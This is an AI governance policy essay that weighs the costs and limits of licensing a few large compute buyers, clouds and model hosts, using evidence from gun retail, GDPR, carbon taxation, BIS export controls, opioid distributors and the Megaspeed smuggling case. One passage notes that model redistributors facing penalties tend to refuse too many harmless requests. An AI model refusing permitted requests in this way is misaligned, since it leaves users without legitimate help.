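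Shops that sell more guns will have more of them traced, so sales volume partly explains why some shops have more traces than others. But a study of 421 California handgun retailers in *Injury Prevention* (Wintemute, Cook and Wright, 2005) found that some shops sold far more guns later used in violent crimes than their sales volume would predict. The risk was higher at shops where a larger share of would-be buyers failed a background check. Traces are imperfect evidence, because police don't trace every gun and a dealer may have lawfully sold a gun that was later stolen.

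Once officials identify the risky sellers, changing one seller's behavior can have a large effect. Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2006) studied a Milwaukee shop that had sold more than half of the guns police recovered from criminals soon after purchase. After the shop stopped selling small, cheap handguns in 1999, 44% fewer new guns turned up in crimes across the city. This was one shop in one city, and it changed its policy voluntarily after bad publicity.

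These studies support concentrating enforcement on a few firms, but the firms were selected by their track records, not their size. A license for only the largest dealers would have missed some of the worst sources of crime guns and burdened many shops that caused little harm. The tracing worked only because small dealers had to keep records too. AI has no comparable system for tracing misuse to the company that supplied the model, so nobody knows whether 1% of hosts account for half of the misuse or it is spread evenly.

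### Whether the dangerous buyer is a large one

Compute buying for training is probably concentrated enough for licensing to work, at least where the danger comes from the most capable models. Only a small group of developers can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so licensing purchases of that size would cover almost all of the relevant training. It would still miss specialized biological models and developers that catch up cheaply by copying a leading model's output.

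Within that small group, spending is a poor guide to risk. The developer with the smallest budget may have the weakest security or test the least before release, much as a medium-sized gun shop can have the worst sales practices. An authority would therefore need to cover all the frontier developers rather than just the top two or three, which is feasible when there are so few.

Buyers who would misuse a model are usually too small for any compute threshold to matter. Kimi K3 can run privately on 24 H100s, which are roughly 3% of the remote-access threshold and cost about $8,000 a week to rent. Someone who buys access to a model from a host needs no chips and looks like any other customer.

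Licensing large redistributors could still reach this person if most misuse passes through them. That depends on how much these companies sell and how often their customers misuse it. Suppose large clouds handle 90% of requests, and one in a million of those is part of an attack. Small hosts handle the other 10%, but they attract people the clouds have turned away, and 20 in a million of their requests are part of an attack. Out of every ten million requests, the clouds would handle nine malicious ones and the small hosts 20. The clouds would have 90% of the volume but only 31% of the misuse. The two groups would handle equal amounts of misuse if the small hosts' rate were nine times the clouds' rate.

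The rates are unknown, and there are plausible reasons for either result. Large clouds have bigger security teams and can recognize patterns across many customers. But they also sell the most capable closed models, and an attacker may go unnoticed more easily among millions of customers. A single large adversary can also look like many small ones, as Alibaba did if Anthropic's accusation about fraudulent accounts is true.

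So the premise holds fairly well for frontier training, but it is a guess for misuse. A regulator would have to collect incident records from small hosts as well as large ones to know whether to rely on it for misuse.

### Whether licensing would make the market more concentrated

Critics object that the fixed cost of compliance would drive small firms out of the market. A cost of $2 million a year would be 10% of revenue for a host that earns $20 million, but 0.01% for a cloud company that earns $20 billion.

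Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, offers some evidence of how regulation can affect market concentration. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites used 15% fewer of these vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep big vendors than small ones, so the vendor market's Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained relative to their competitors. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared, but they persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators examined most closely.

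Supporters of licensing reply that the GDPR applied to small companies, while a license with a high threshold would exempt them, much as New York's register does. An exempt host would have lower costs than its licensed competitors and might gain customers from them.

This is a good answer to the direct costs, but the vendors in the GDPR study also lost business because websites, which had their own legal duties, found it safer to work with large, familiar partners. A licensed cloud company that had to answer for its resellers could likewise drop the small ones, even if the law exempted them. That would strengthen companies that already have considerable power. Amazon and Google collected about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales through their marketplaces in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic also warns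 investors that its cloud partners could favor their own models.

A license requirement set at 12 million TPP would apply almost from the start to most of the specialized clouds, the newest serious competitors to the hyperscalers. A revenue threshold would give these companies time to grow, but it would also exempt the small hosts that misusers might turn to when a large cloud refuses them.

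## Whether overseeing few firms costs less

Licensing 50 firms instead of 5,000 saves money only on the work that an authority must repeat for each firm. Writing the rules costs about the same either way, and one large firm may place thousands of orders that each need a decision. A simple formula separates these costs:

yearly cost = F + (L × number of licensees) + (T × number of transactions)

*F* is the fixed cost of having a licensing system, which covers lawyers, secure computer systems, and specialists who can test a model or check a data center's records. *L* is the yearly cost of overseeing each licensee, including reviewing its application and inspecting its sites. *T* is the cost of deciding on each purchase, shipment, or new customer that needs approval.

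A concentrated market has fewer firms to license, but the regulator's fixed cost stays the same. If the licensed firms pay for the regulator, as New York's large developers will, each pays more when there are fewer of them. Ten firms splitting the cost of a $10 million regulator equally would pay $1 million each, while 100 firms would pay $100,000 each.

The number of cases to review depends on whether a license covers a single order or a whole company. BIS usually decides on chip exports order by order, so a buyer that places 2,000 orders can create 2,000 cases. The standing authorizations in the AI Diffusion Rule would have replaced many such cases with one review of the company.

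### An invented market

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 buyers account for 70% of compute purchases, the next 45 for 20%, and 5,000 others for the remaining 10%. Suppose also that overseeing each licensee costs $200,000 a year.

| Group | Share of activity | Yearly cost | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 largest buyers | 70% | $1 million | About $14,000 |
| Next 45 | 20% | $9 million | $450,000 |
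| 5,000 others | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million |

An authority could cover 90% of the activity for $10 million, but covering the last 10% would cost another $1 billion.

Adding the fixed cost makes the narrowest license look less attractive. If F is $50 million, licensing the 5 largest buyers costs $51 million in total and licensing all 50 costs $60 million, so the authority gets 20 more points of coverage for 18% more money. The cost of reviewing transactions could matter even more. If each of the 5 largest buyers made 2,000 purchases a year and each purchase cost $5,000 to review, the reviews would cost $50 million, compared with $1 million for the licenses.

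It is also unrealistic to assume that every licensee costs $200,000 to oversee, because a company with data centers in a dozen countries takes far more work to inspect than a firm with one room of servers. But even if each of the 5 largest buyers cost $20 million a year to oversee, that would be about $1.4 million per point of activity, still far below the $100 million for the small firms. The average large buyer in this example has 7,000 times the activity of the average small one, so overseeing it costs less per point of activity unless the total is at least 7,000 times as high.

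Overseeing small firms could cost less per point than overseeing large buyers if the authority asked very little of the small firms. Suppose they only had to file a form that cost the authority $2,000 a year to process. Processing forms from all 5,000 would cost $10 million a year, or $1 million per point, compared with $1.4 million for the large buyers. An authority can therefore afford to register many small firms even where licensing them would cost too much.

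The result changes more if most of the harm comes from the last 10%. Suppose the small firms cause 60% of the harm, the middle group 10% and the largest buyers 30%. The authority's $10 million then pays for licensing firms that cause only 40% of the harm, and licensing the small firms still costs $1 billion.

The authority could instead look for the worst small firms. If harm among them were as concentrated as the crime-gun traces that the ATF reported, 1.2% of them, or 60 firms, would cause 57% of the harm from small firms. Licensing those 60 would cost $12 million and cover another 34% of the total harm. However, the authority would first need records from all 5,000 small firms to identify those 60.

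### Taxing carbon at the refinery

Tax experts have studied a similar problem with greenhouse gases, which come from hundreds of millions of cars, furnaces and factories. In *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, Metcalf and Weisbach (2009) looked for the cheapest places for the US government to collect a tax on these emissions. They found that collecting the tax at fewer than 3,000 points could cover about 80% of US emissions, and that a modest extra cost could raise this to almost 90%.

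The saving is greatest for oil. The United States had 146 operating refineries in 2008, compared with about 247 million registered motor vehicles. For coal, the government could tax 1,438 mines. Natural gas came from almost 450,000 wells, but the 500 largest operators produced more than 93% of it.

A later estimate shows how the cost rises as coverage grows. *Pro Growth Carbon Tax* (2019), an Alliance for Market Solutions paper in favor of the tax, estimates that about 2,300 sources would cover 80% of emissions and 6,000 would cover close to 90%. That is about 29 sources for each percentage point up to 80%, and 370 for each point after that. Metcalf and Weisbach would keep adding sources as long as the benefit of adding the next one exceeded the cost of collecting from it. An authority could set a licensing threshold by the same rule, if it could estimate the benefit.

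Carbon suits this approach because a fuel's emissions are known in advance. A gallon of gasoline releases the same amount of carbon in a taxi as in a lawn mower, so the government can tax the fuel without measuring what each engine emits. The main exception is fuel that nobody burns, such as oil that ends up in asphalt, which would need a tax credit. Officials also don't need to deal with drivers, because the refinery raises its price, which gives drivers a reason to use less.

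The effect of an hour of computing on an H100 depends on the customer, who may use it to recommend shoes or to break into a hospital's network. A license also doesn't automatically affect customers down the chain, as a higher price does. Someone has to find out what customers are doing and refuse the dangerous ones, which is why the remote-access rule makes data centers ask about their customers' customers. Licensing the few firms at the top therefore still requires some of the downstream work that a carbon tax avoids.

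A closer comparison is nitrous oxide from farming, which made up almost 4% of US emissions. The amount released depends on the soil, the fertilizer, irrigation and how farmers work the land, so Metcalf and Weisbach conclude that a tax could be correct only on average. Taxing artificial fertilizer might also lead farmers to spread more manure, which releases the gas too. Chip-hours are likewise a poor measure of most misuse, although they are a good measure of whether someone could train a very large model, because that takes an enormous number of them no matter who does it.

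Metcalf and Weisbach suggest another method for the gases in car air conditioners, which leak where nobody can measure them. The government would tax the gas at the start as if all of it would escape, then refund the tax on any gas that someone recycled. A licensing authority could similarly presume that a very large compute buyer is training a frontier model, and relax its conditions if the buyer documents a different use. BIS's exemption for recommender systems works roughly like this. Such a presumption leaves the authority less to investigate by making the buyer prove more.

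### Few developers, many specialists

*Certified Safe* (2024) makes the most direct case that overseeing few AI firms costs less. It proposes that a government agency approve frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before training a model above a compute threshold, and again before releasing it. Training runs could cost $1 billion by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032, so few firms could afford to take part, and few models would be under review at once. The agency would have fewer sites to inspect and need fewer experts, and it could answer each developer sooner. *Certified Safe* therefore rates the danger of having too many firms to regulate as "shallow", its lowest grade.

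Overseeing fewer firms means fewer inspections, but a single licensee can still create a lot of work for the regulator. Few companies make large passenger aircraft, yet the Federal Aviation Administration's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. Some of them work on helicopters, engines and smaller aircraft, but large airplanes alone must meet thousands of detailed conditions, and testing a new design takes thousands of hours of flight.

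The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, supervises about 30,000 medical products and 40,000 facilities, according to *Certified Safe*, which puts the agency's 2024 budget for medical product safety at $4.6 billion. That is roughly $120,000 per facility, the same order of magnitude as the $200,000 in the invented market. The average covers both routine inspections and reviews of drug trials that can take years, so it is a poor guide to the cost of overseeing an AI laboratory. *Certified Safe* expects an AI regulator to need far less money in total than the FDA, which is plausible with so few firms to oversee.

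The number of firms to inspect may also not stay small. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that the cost of training a model as capable as one at the threshold of 10^26 operations would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028, and below $100,000 before 2030. Thousands of organizations can afford $100,000. The agency could raise the threshold to limit its workload, but it would then stop reviewing models it once considered dangerous enough to check. *Certified Safe* describes this as one of the hardest problems for its plan and suggests lighter duties for smaller models.

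Experts would be hard to hire in any case. About 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with 9% of all people with doctorates. *Certified Safe* suggests that the agency could bring in academics, charge developers fees as the FDA does, and let trusted developers run many of the tests themselves.

Leaving tests to the company saves the regulator staff but makes deception easier. Volkswagen was very easy for regulators to find, yet it put devices in 11 million diesel vehicles that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. It gave regulators false explanations until an employee told them the truth in August 2015.

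### Costs that move to the licensed firm

A government can make oversight look cheap by having the licensed firms do most of it. According to Egan and Heim's figures for US banking, financial institutions spend about $178 complying with financial-crime rules for every dollar in the budget of the federal unit that enforces many of them. The spending and budget figures come from different years, and other agencies also enforce the rules, so the true ratio is lower. The institutions' customers ultimately pay much of this expense.

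Cloud providers would probably spend much less. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties only to providers that can support large-scale AI, and to customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Providers already collect much of the necessary information, for purposes such as billing and marketing. They also have experience with legal duties, including rules on personal data and on reporting child sexual abuse material.

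The saving depends on checking only large customers. Suppose a thorough check costs $10,000 and a provider has 200 customers above the threshold, for a total of $2 million. If the rule instead required a quick $5 check of each of 4 million accounts, the provider would spend $20 million and learn less about its large customers. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for identity checks had no size threshold, so it would have raised costs in this way even though it regulated few providers.

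Having a provider check its customers, instead of an official, can still reduce the total cost to society, because the provider already knows them and the official would not. But that saving depends on who does the checking, so it would exist even if the cloud market had many more providers, as banking does.

Firms also face higher costs when an agency gives them too little help. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warns that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry, which makes compliance harder. BIS's exporter services office still responded to 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*. The increase may be partly because companies found the rules more confusing.

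### The agency that would do the work

BIS is the obvious US agency to license large compute buyers, because it already licenses chip exports. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) describes it as a 500-person agency that controls exports of everything from commercial aircraft to semiconductors. It has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to Tom's Hardware (*US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*).

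#### Slower licenses

BIS now processes fewer applications but takes longer on each. In fiscal 2023 it handled nearly 38,000, taking an average of 38 days each, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). In calendar 2025 it handled about 30,500, taking an average of 62 days each. A heavier caseload can't explain the delay. Staff losses, harder cases and policy decisions are more likely causes, and licensing fewer firms would not fix any of them.

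In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed the department's current leadership and compared the 62 days with the 38 days of 2023. But BIS says the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, before that leadership arrived. It also points out that 62 days is well under the legal limit of 90, that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its reviews, and that it has stopped what it calls the "rubber-stamping" of applications. Closer scrutiny may therefore explain some of the delay.

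Some technology companies report much longer waits than the average. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* describes a survey that the think tank ran from January to March 2026. Of the exporters who answered, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the legal limit. Just over half said they had lost business because of the delays. The survey is weak evidence of how long a typical license takes, because only 31 people gave substantive answers, CSIS reached them through trade associations that want faster licensing, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

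The survey is better evidence about what concentration can achieve, because its respondents were the kind of applicants a narrow license would cover. Of the respondents, 94% worked for companies with more than 500 employees, and the same share had full-time export compliance staff. Despite their size and experience, they did not get quick decisions. Some complained that BIS had too few people who understood semiconductors. Several thought BIS was holding applications for China until its leaders settled on a policy, a delay that more staff would not fix.

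Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to export chips even to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom.

#### Few officers abroad

Licensing a foreign data center also requires someone to visit it. BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to an Atlantic article summarized in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Atlantic also reported that BIS agents had been serving as bodyguards for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, typically three or four at a time. The Commerce Department acknowledged the temporary assignments, citing threats against him, and said it had increased the number of agents. BIS has asked Congress for 290 more agents, which would more than double the force.

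In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks on how buyers in 73 countries were using American goods, and officers stationed abroad did about 88% of them. If those officers were the dozen agents overseas, each did about 135 checks that year, or more than two a week. That pace may give an agent enough time to confirm that a machine tool is still in its factory, but it leaves little time to examine the customer records of a large data center.

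BIS has also struggled to follow up on its checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined checks on goods after delivery in China and Hong Kong. BIS selected 174 shipments for a check in fiscal 2024, out of about 1.79 million exports. Most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods, so checks under a license limited to advanced chips could cover a much larger share of shipments. But of the 642 checks that BIS had selected since fiscal 2020, 99 remained open in its records. Officers had never carried out 23 of those 99, and 38 of the other 76 had been open for more than a year.

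BIS managers learned of these gaps only from the auditors, partly because the agency's case system could not alert them to overdue work. A better system would be a fixed cost, since BIS would need one whether it oversaw five licensees or 5,000. Better information also helps only if officials act on it. In the CBS News report *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), one former department employee said that BIS officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia where Nvidia chips had been delivered, and that the department's directors did nothing.

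#### What a license would add

The November 2026 rule is already adding to BIS's work. Besides licenses for data centers, it requires them for some transfers by chip factories and packaging companies when BIS has not approved or authorized the chip's designer. According to Holland & Knight, designers based in Israel and some other countries cannot get "authorized" status. BIS must also decide on even small chip orders for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

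Money is probably not the main obstacle to expanding the agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for $239 million for defense-related work in fiscal 2026, about twice the 2024 amount (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025). Spending $20 million a year on each of the five largest buyers in the invented market would total $100 million, more than 40% of that request. But $100 million is less than a tenth of a percent of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter of 2026, so a small fee on chip sales could cover it. Enforcement also brings in money. BIS's enforcement arm had $87 million in fiscal 2025, and its cases produced $192 million in penalties, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*.

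Finding the people would be harder. If each of the five largest buyers needed ten specialists and each of the next 45 needed one, BIS would have to hire 95 people, increasing its staff by almost a fifth. Many of the new hires would need to know enough about AI data centers to question the companies that build them, and those companies can pay far more than the government does.

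## Whether large firms can be credibly threatened

An agency the size of BIS can investigate only a few companies thoroughly each year. Those investigations will deter other companies from breaking the rules only if those companies fear the penalty, and they will fear it only if they think officials would impose it. Licensing also assumes that a company that wants to obey can control what its customers do.

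### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A firm that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of punishment × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose an authority investigates ten randomly chosen firms a year and always finds any violation, and that a firm earns $50 million by breaking the rule.

| Firms covered | Chance of punishment | Penalty must exceed |
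|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | $100 million |
| 200 | 5% | $1 billion |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | $10 billion |

A large cloud company can pay a $100 million fine and has a strong reason to avoid one. Threatening a small reseller with a $10 billion fine adds little, because the firm can't lose more than it owns. If it owns $3 million and, as one of 2,000 firms, has a 0.5% chance of being fined, its expected penalty is only $15,000. The threat of prison for its owners could add enough deterrence, but only if they live where the authority can have them arrested.

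The example overstates the advantage of concentration because it assumes that every firm gains the same amount by cheating. A firm with 100 times the sales can often gain 100 times as much. If each of the 20 large firms could gain $5 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion for them too. The remaining advantage of concentration is that some large firms could pay a penalty of that size.

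US export law partly addresses this problem by letting BIS impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. If a smuggler earns a 20% margin on a $1 billion order, the gain is $200 million and the maximum fine is $2 billion, so any chance of punishment above 10% makes the deal unprofitable. Ten investigations a year provide that chance only if there are fewer than 100 firms to investigate.

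*The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), by Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer, models an authority that can punish only a limited number of violators. Suppose it oversees 20 firms and can punish one a year. If all 20 break the rule, each has a 5% chance of punishment, and cheating is worth the risk. If only one breaks it, that firm is certain to be punished, and cheating isn't worth it. Widespread cheating and widespread obedience are therefore both stable under the same rule and budget.

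Kleiman and Kilmer use game theory and computer simulations to show that an authority needs fewer punishments to stop firms from cheating if it concentrates them than if it spreads them at random. Suppose the authority can punish only one firm a year and announces an order of priority. Firm A knows that it will be punished if it cheats, whatever the others do, so it obeys. Firm B then knows that it is next in line, so it obeys too, and so on down the list. Because each firm has a reason to obey, the authority may end up punishing nobody.

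In theory the scheme works as well for 2,000 firms as for 20, but the authority has to notice each violation, which is much easier with 20. The scheme also depends heavily on the first firm believing the threat. If Firm A thinks the authority would never dare to punish it, Firm A will cheat, and the firms behind it will have less to fear.

### Secrets in large companies

Large firms have more trouble hiding violations than small ones. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2016), by Henrik Kleven, Claus Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez, explains why employers report wages honestly when they and their workers could both save tax by hiding them. A large firm can't operate without accurate records, and many employees see those records. Any of them might reveal the truth after a quarrel, for a reward or by accident.

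If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, a secret shared by ten people has a 90% chance of lasting the year, while one shared by 500 has less than a 1% chance.

An experiment in Denmark fits this account. Kleven, Kreiner, Saez and two colleagues studied more than 40,000 taxpayers, and the tax authority audited a random half of them. People hid almost none of the income that employers and banks had reported, but a substantial part of the income they were left to report themselves. However, an employer gains little by hiding wages, while a company that diverts chips may gain a great deal.

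Whether a secret gets out depends on how many people know it, and a large company can confine it to a few. The Justice Department has charged the co-founder of Super Micro, a California server maker, with smuggling $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, which he denies. According to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, the case began with Commerce Department investigators. If the charge is true, the scheme grew very large before officials found it, despite the company's size.

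### Which firms can act as gatekeepers

Even a well-deterred company is of limited use if it can't control its customers. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, in *Gatekeepers* (1986), gave four conditions under which it makes sense to hold a third party responsible for stopping someone else's misconduct:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practical penalty deters the wrongdoers themselves.
2. The third party has too little reason of its own to stop them.
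3. It can stop them reliably, even if they look for another supplier.
4. The law can get it to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Chip sellers, clouds and redistributors mostly meet the first two conditions. A smuggler in another country may be beyond the reach of American courts, and the companies earn money from questionable customers. For example, OpenAI and Google have supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report that the Atlantic Council cites. Those sales were legal, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely military ties. The firms differ more on the last two conditions.

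A chip seller can refuse an order, and a refused buyer has few other places to get comparable chips. But the seller soon loses track of the chips it has sold. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026, that smuggled chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

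Nvidia's experience with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to check where hardware is. Huang said that servers often sat in boxes at data centers for weeks or months, and that Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed did not want it to look in all of them. Nvidia told the US government that the hardware was where it should be. Bloomberg's analysis of trade records later indicated that Nvidia had missed 50,000 chips that Megaspeed bought through hardware partners, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. Nvidia said it had since inspected more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but would not say how many chips it found.

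Some lawmakers think Nvidia could have done much better. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast said Nvidia's controls were probably those of a company that makes video game chips. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia has since announced that some overseas cloud providers must verify where its chips are. That would help Nvidia detect smuggling, but it would not reveal what a customer computes.

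Cloud providers meet the conditions better, at least for large training runs, which they can detect and stop. Kraakman's third condition requires that a refused customer can't simply go to a rival, so a license would have to cover every provider with enough chips for the job. A provider may also break the rules itself. US officials suspected Megaspeed of diverting chips, and a gatekeeper that shares in the profits of misconduct needs as much oversight as its customers.

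A redistributor of a closed model can close a dangerous customer's account, but it first has to find that customer among a very large number of users. If it faces a penalty for every dangerous request it misses and loses little by refusing a harmless one, it will tend to refuse too many harmless requests. Hosts of open weights have the same difficulty, and a customer they refuse can also go to another host or, with enough money, run the model privately. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for clouds that rent out enough chips to train a frontier model and weakest for hosts of open weights.

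### When a firm is too important to punish

Becker's condition assumes that an authority will punish every violation it finds. If firms doubt that, the condition becomes

chance of discovery × chance that the authority acts × penalty > gain

If 20 firms could each gain $50 million from a violation, the penalty needed to deter them rises from $100 million when the authority always acts to $1 billion when it has only a 10% chance of acting. That is the same penalty needed for 200 firms facing an authority that always acts. An authority that is unlikely to act can therefore lose the whole advantage of having fewer firms to watch.

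A regulator has reasons to hesitate before suspending a large firm's license in a concentrated market. If three cloud providers serve most of a country's hospitals and banks, suspending one would hurt many people who did nothing wrong. Raising the maximum penalty may not help, because officials are least likely to use a penalty that would destroy the company.

Large firms may also influence the officials who oversee them. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often get the regulation they want, a problem now known as *regulatory capture*. If a rule saves ten companies $1 billion in total, each gains an average of $100 million and has a strong reason to lobby for it, while each member of the public loses only a few dollars. Regulators also depend on the companies for technical information and sometimes for future jobs.

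In early 2026, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales to China. Nvidia then collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and its general counsel, Tim Teter, presented the Chinese companies' position to US agencies, according to a House committee's summary of his testimony reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Agencies routinely consult the companies they regulate, but these edits came from buyers the conditions were partly meant to restrain. It is unclear whether the department accepted any of them.

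### The opioid distributors

American drug distribution is a long-running test of whether an authority will punish large licensed firms. A distributor needs a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) for each warehouse that ships opioids. This registration is in effect a license, because the DEA can refuse, suspend or revoke it. Distributors must report suspicious orders, such as a small-town pharmacy asking for far more pills than its customers could need.

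Opioid distribution was concentrated, and the DEA received data on shipments. Six companies distributed 75% of the oxycodone and hydrocodone pills shipped from 2006 to 2012, according to The Washington Post's 2019 analysis of those data. The DEA took action against each of the three largest wholesalers, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, over how they controlled opioid orders.

| Year | Company | Payment | Suspension |
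|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | AmerisourceBergen | None | One Florida warehouse, for several months |
| 2008 | McKesson | $13.25 million | None |
| 2008 | Cardinal | $34 million | Three warehouses, until the company settled |
| 2012 | Cardinal | None at the time | One Florida warehouse, for two years |
| 2016 | Cardinal | $44 million | None |
| 2017 | McKesson | $150 million | Warehouses in four states, for several years |

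The DEA did suspend large distributors, but only at single warehouses and only for controlled drugs, so the companies could keep shipping from their other sites. In 2015 it went further against a smaller distributor, revoking the registration of Masters Pharmaceutical, an Ohio company, and a federal court upheld the decision.

The fines did not prevent repeat violations. McKesson promised better monitoring in 2008 but acknowledged in 2017 that it had failed to report some suspicious orders since 2009. It paid $150 million, less than 0.1% of its annual revenue. The Washington Post and CBS's 60 Minutes reported that DEA investigators had wanted a fine of more than $1 billion and criminal charges.

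Enforcement also weakened while the epidemic grew. The Washington Post reported in 2016 that immediate suspensions of all registrants, including doctors and pharmacies, fell from 65 in fiscal 2011 to nine in fiscal 2014. Former DEA officials blamed lawyers at headquarters for demanding more evidence. Congress made such suspensions harder in 2016, after the industry lobbied for the change, but this was too late to explain the fall.

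The heaviest penalty came from lawsuits, outside the licensing system. In 2022 the three wholesalers finalized a settlement with states and local governments, agreeing to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years without admitting wrongdoing. Their size helped here because it meant they could pay. The settlement also set up a clearinghouse to combine the three companies' data, so that a pharmacy could no longer hide a large total by dividing its orders among them.

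This history suggests that the threat of losing a license may not deter the largest holders. The DEA had the legal power, few firms to watch and unusually good data, and still did not stop the repeated violations. AI companies might be easier to suspend where customers can switch to another model within days, but replacing a cloud provider that runs a hospital's computer systems would take much longer.

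### Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought up to $13 billion worth of Nvidia servers. Its data centers in Southeast Asia reportedly served Chinese customers, including Alibaba. This was not in itself illegal, but US authorities suspected that some of the chips had gone to China. Megaspeed denies this, and says inspections by Nvidia and by US and Malaysian authorities found no violations.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to the timeline in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the same month. Malaysian trade records from November 2025 showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, worth about $787 million. If the chips arrived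 after June, Nvidia's list did not stop Megaspeed from getting them.

In August 2025, Teter emailed the investigators to ask about the case and wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had authorized him to contact them. The investigators declined to meet him, and Kessler told them to keep handling the case according to the rules. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, which recounts a New York Times report, says there is no evidence that Kessler ordered the investigators to share information or change their findings. Business Today reports that staff had to send requests involving Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval, and that people familiar with the matter said this applied to no other company.

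In late 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work and took over the case as a criminal investigation. Prosecutors can have good reasons to ask for a pause, since a public penalty may warn a suspect. But BIS did not need a criminal conviction to put Megaspeed on its export blacklist, the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State Department, the Pentagon and the trade representative had favored listing Megaspeed for months, but "Commerce has the pen", according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*.

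The Commerce Department listed Megaspeed on November 23, 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. By then the company was in the news over Huang's personal relationship with one of its former executives. The department also listed six other companies, including one that *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) identifies as Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Alibaba called that listing erroneous. The department had not added anyone to the list since October 2025. S&P Global (2026) cites a CSIS finding that by July 2026 this was already the longest gap since 2008.

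It is unclear how much the listing changed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said it would have almost no effect, because the department left out a designation that would extend the listing to foreign-made goods and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. Megaspeed also now faces a presumption of denial instead of an ordinary license requirement.

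The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. In a joint statement, it and the Justice Department credited their own monitoring with uncovering the suspicious activity. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* reports that they also said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

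Four people familiar with the department's enforcement arm, speaking anonymously, gave CBS News a different account. One said that 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips had dwindled after repeated meetings between department leaders and Nvidia executives. The sources also said frustrated investigators had begun taking cases to the FBI. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called any allegation that he interfered "completely false".

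This shows how closely a company central to the market can deal with its regulator, though it doesn't prove that Nvidia's influence delayed the listing. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned on November 12. President Trump pressed the board to bring him back, and has acknowledged that he did so partly out of concern about the falling stock market. A licensing official thinking of suspending Nvidia's exports would know that the president might react in the same way.

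### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

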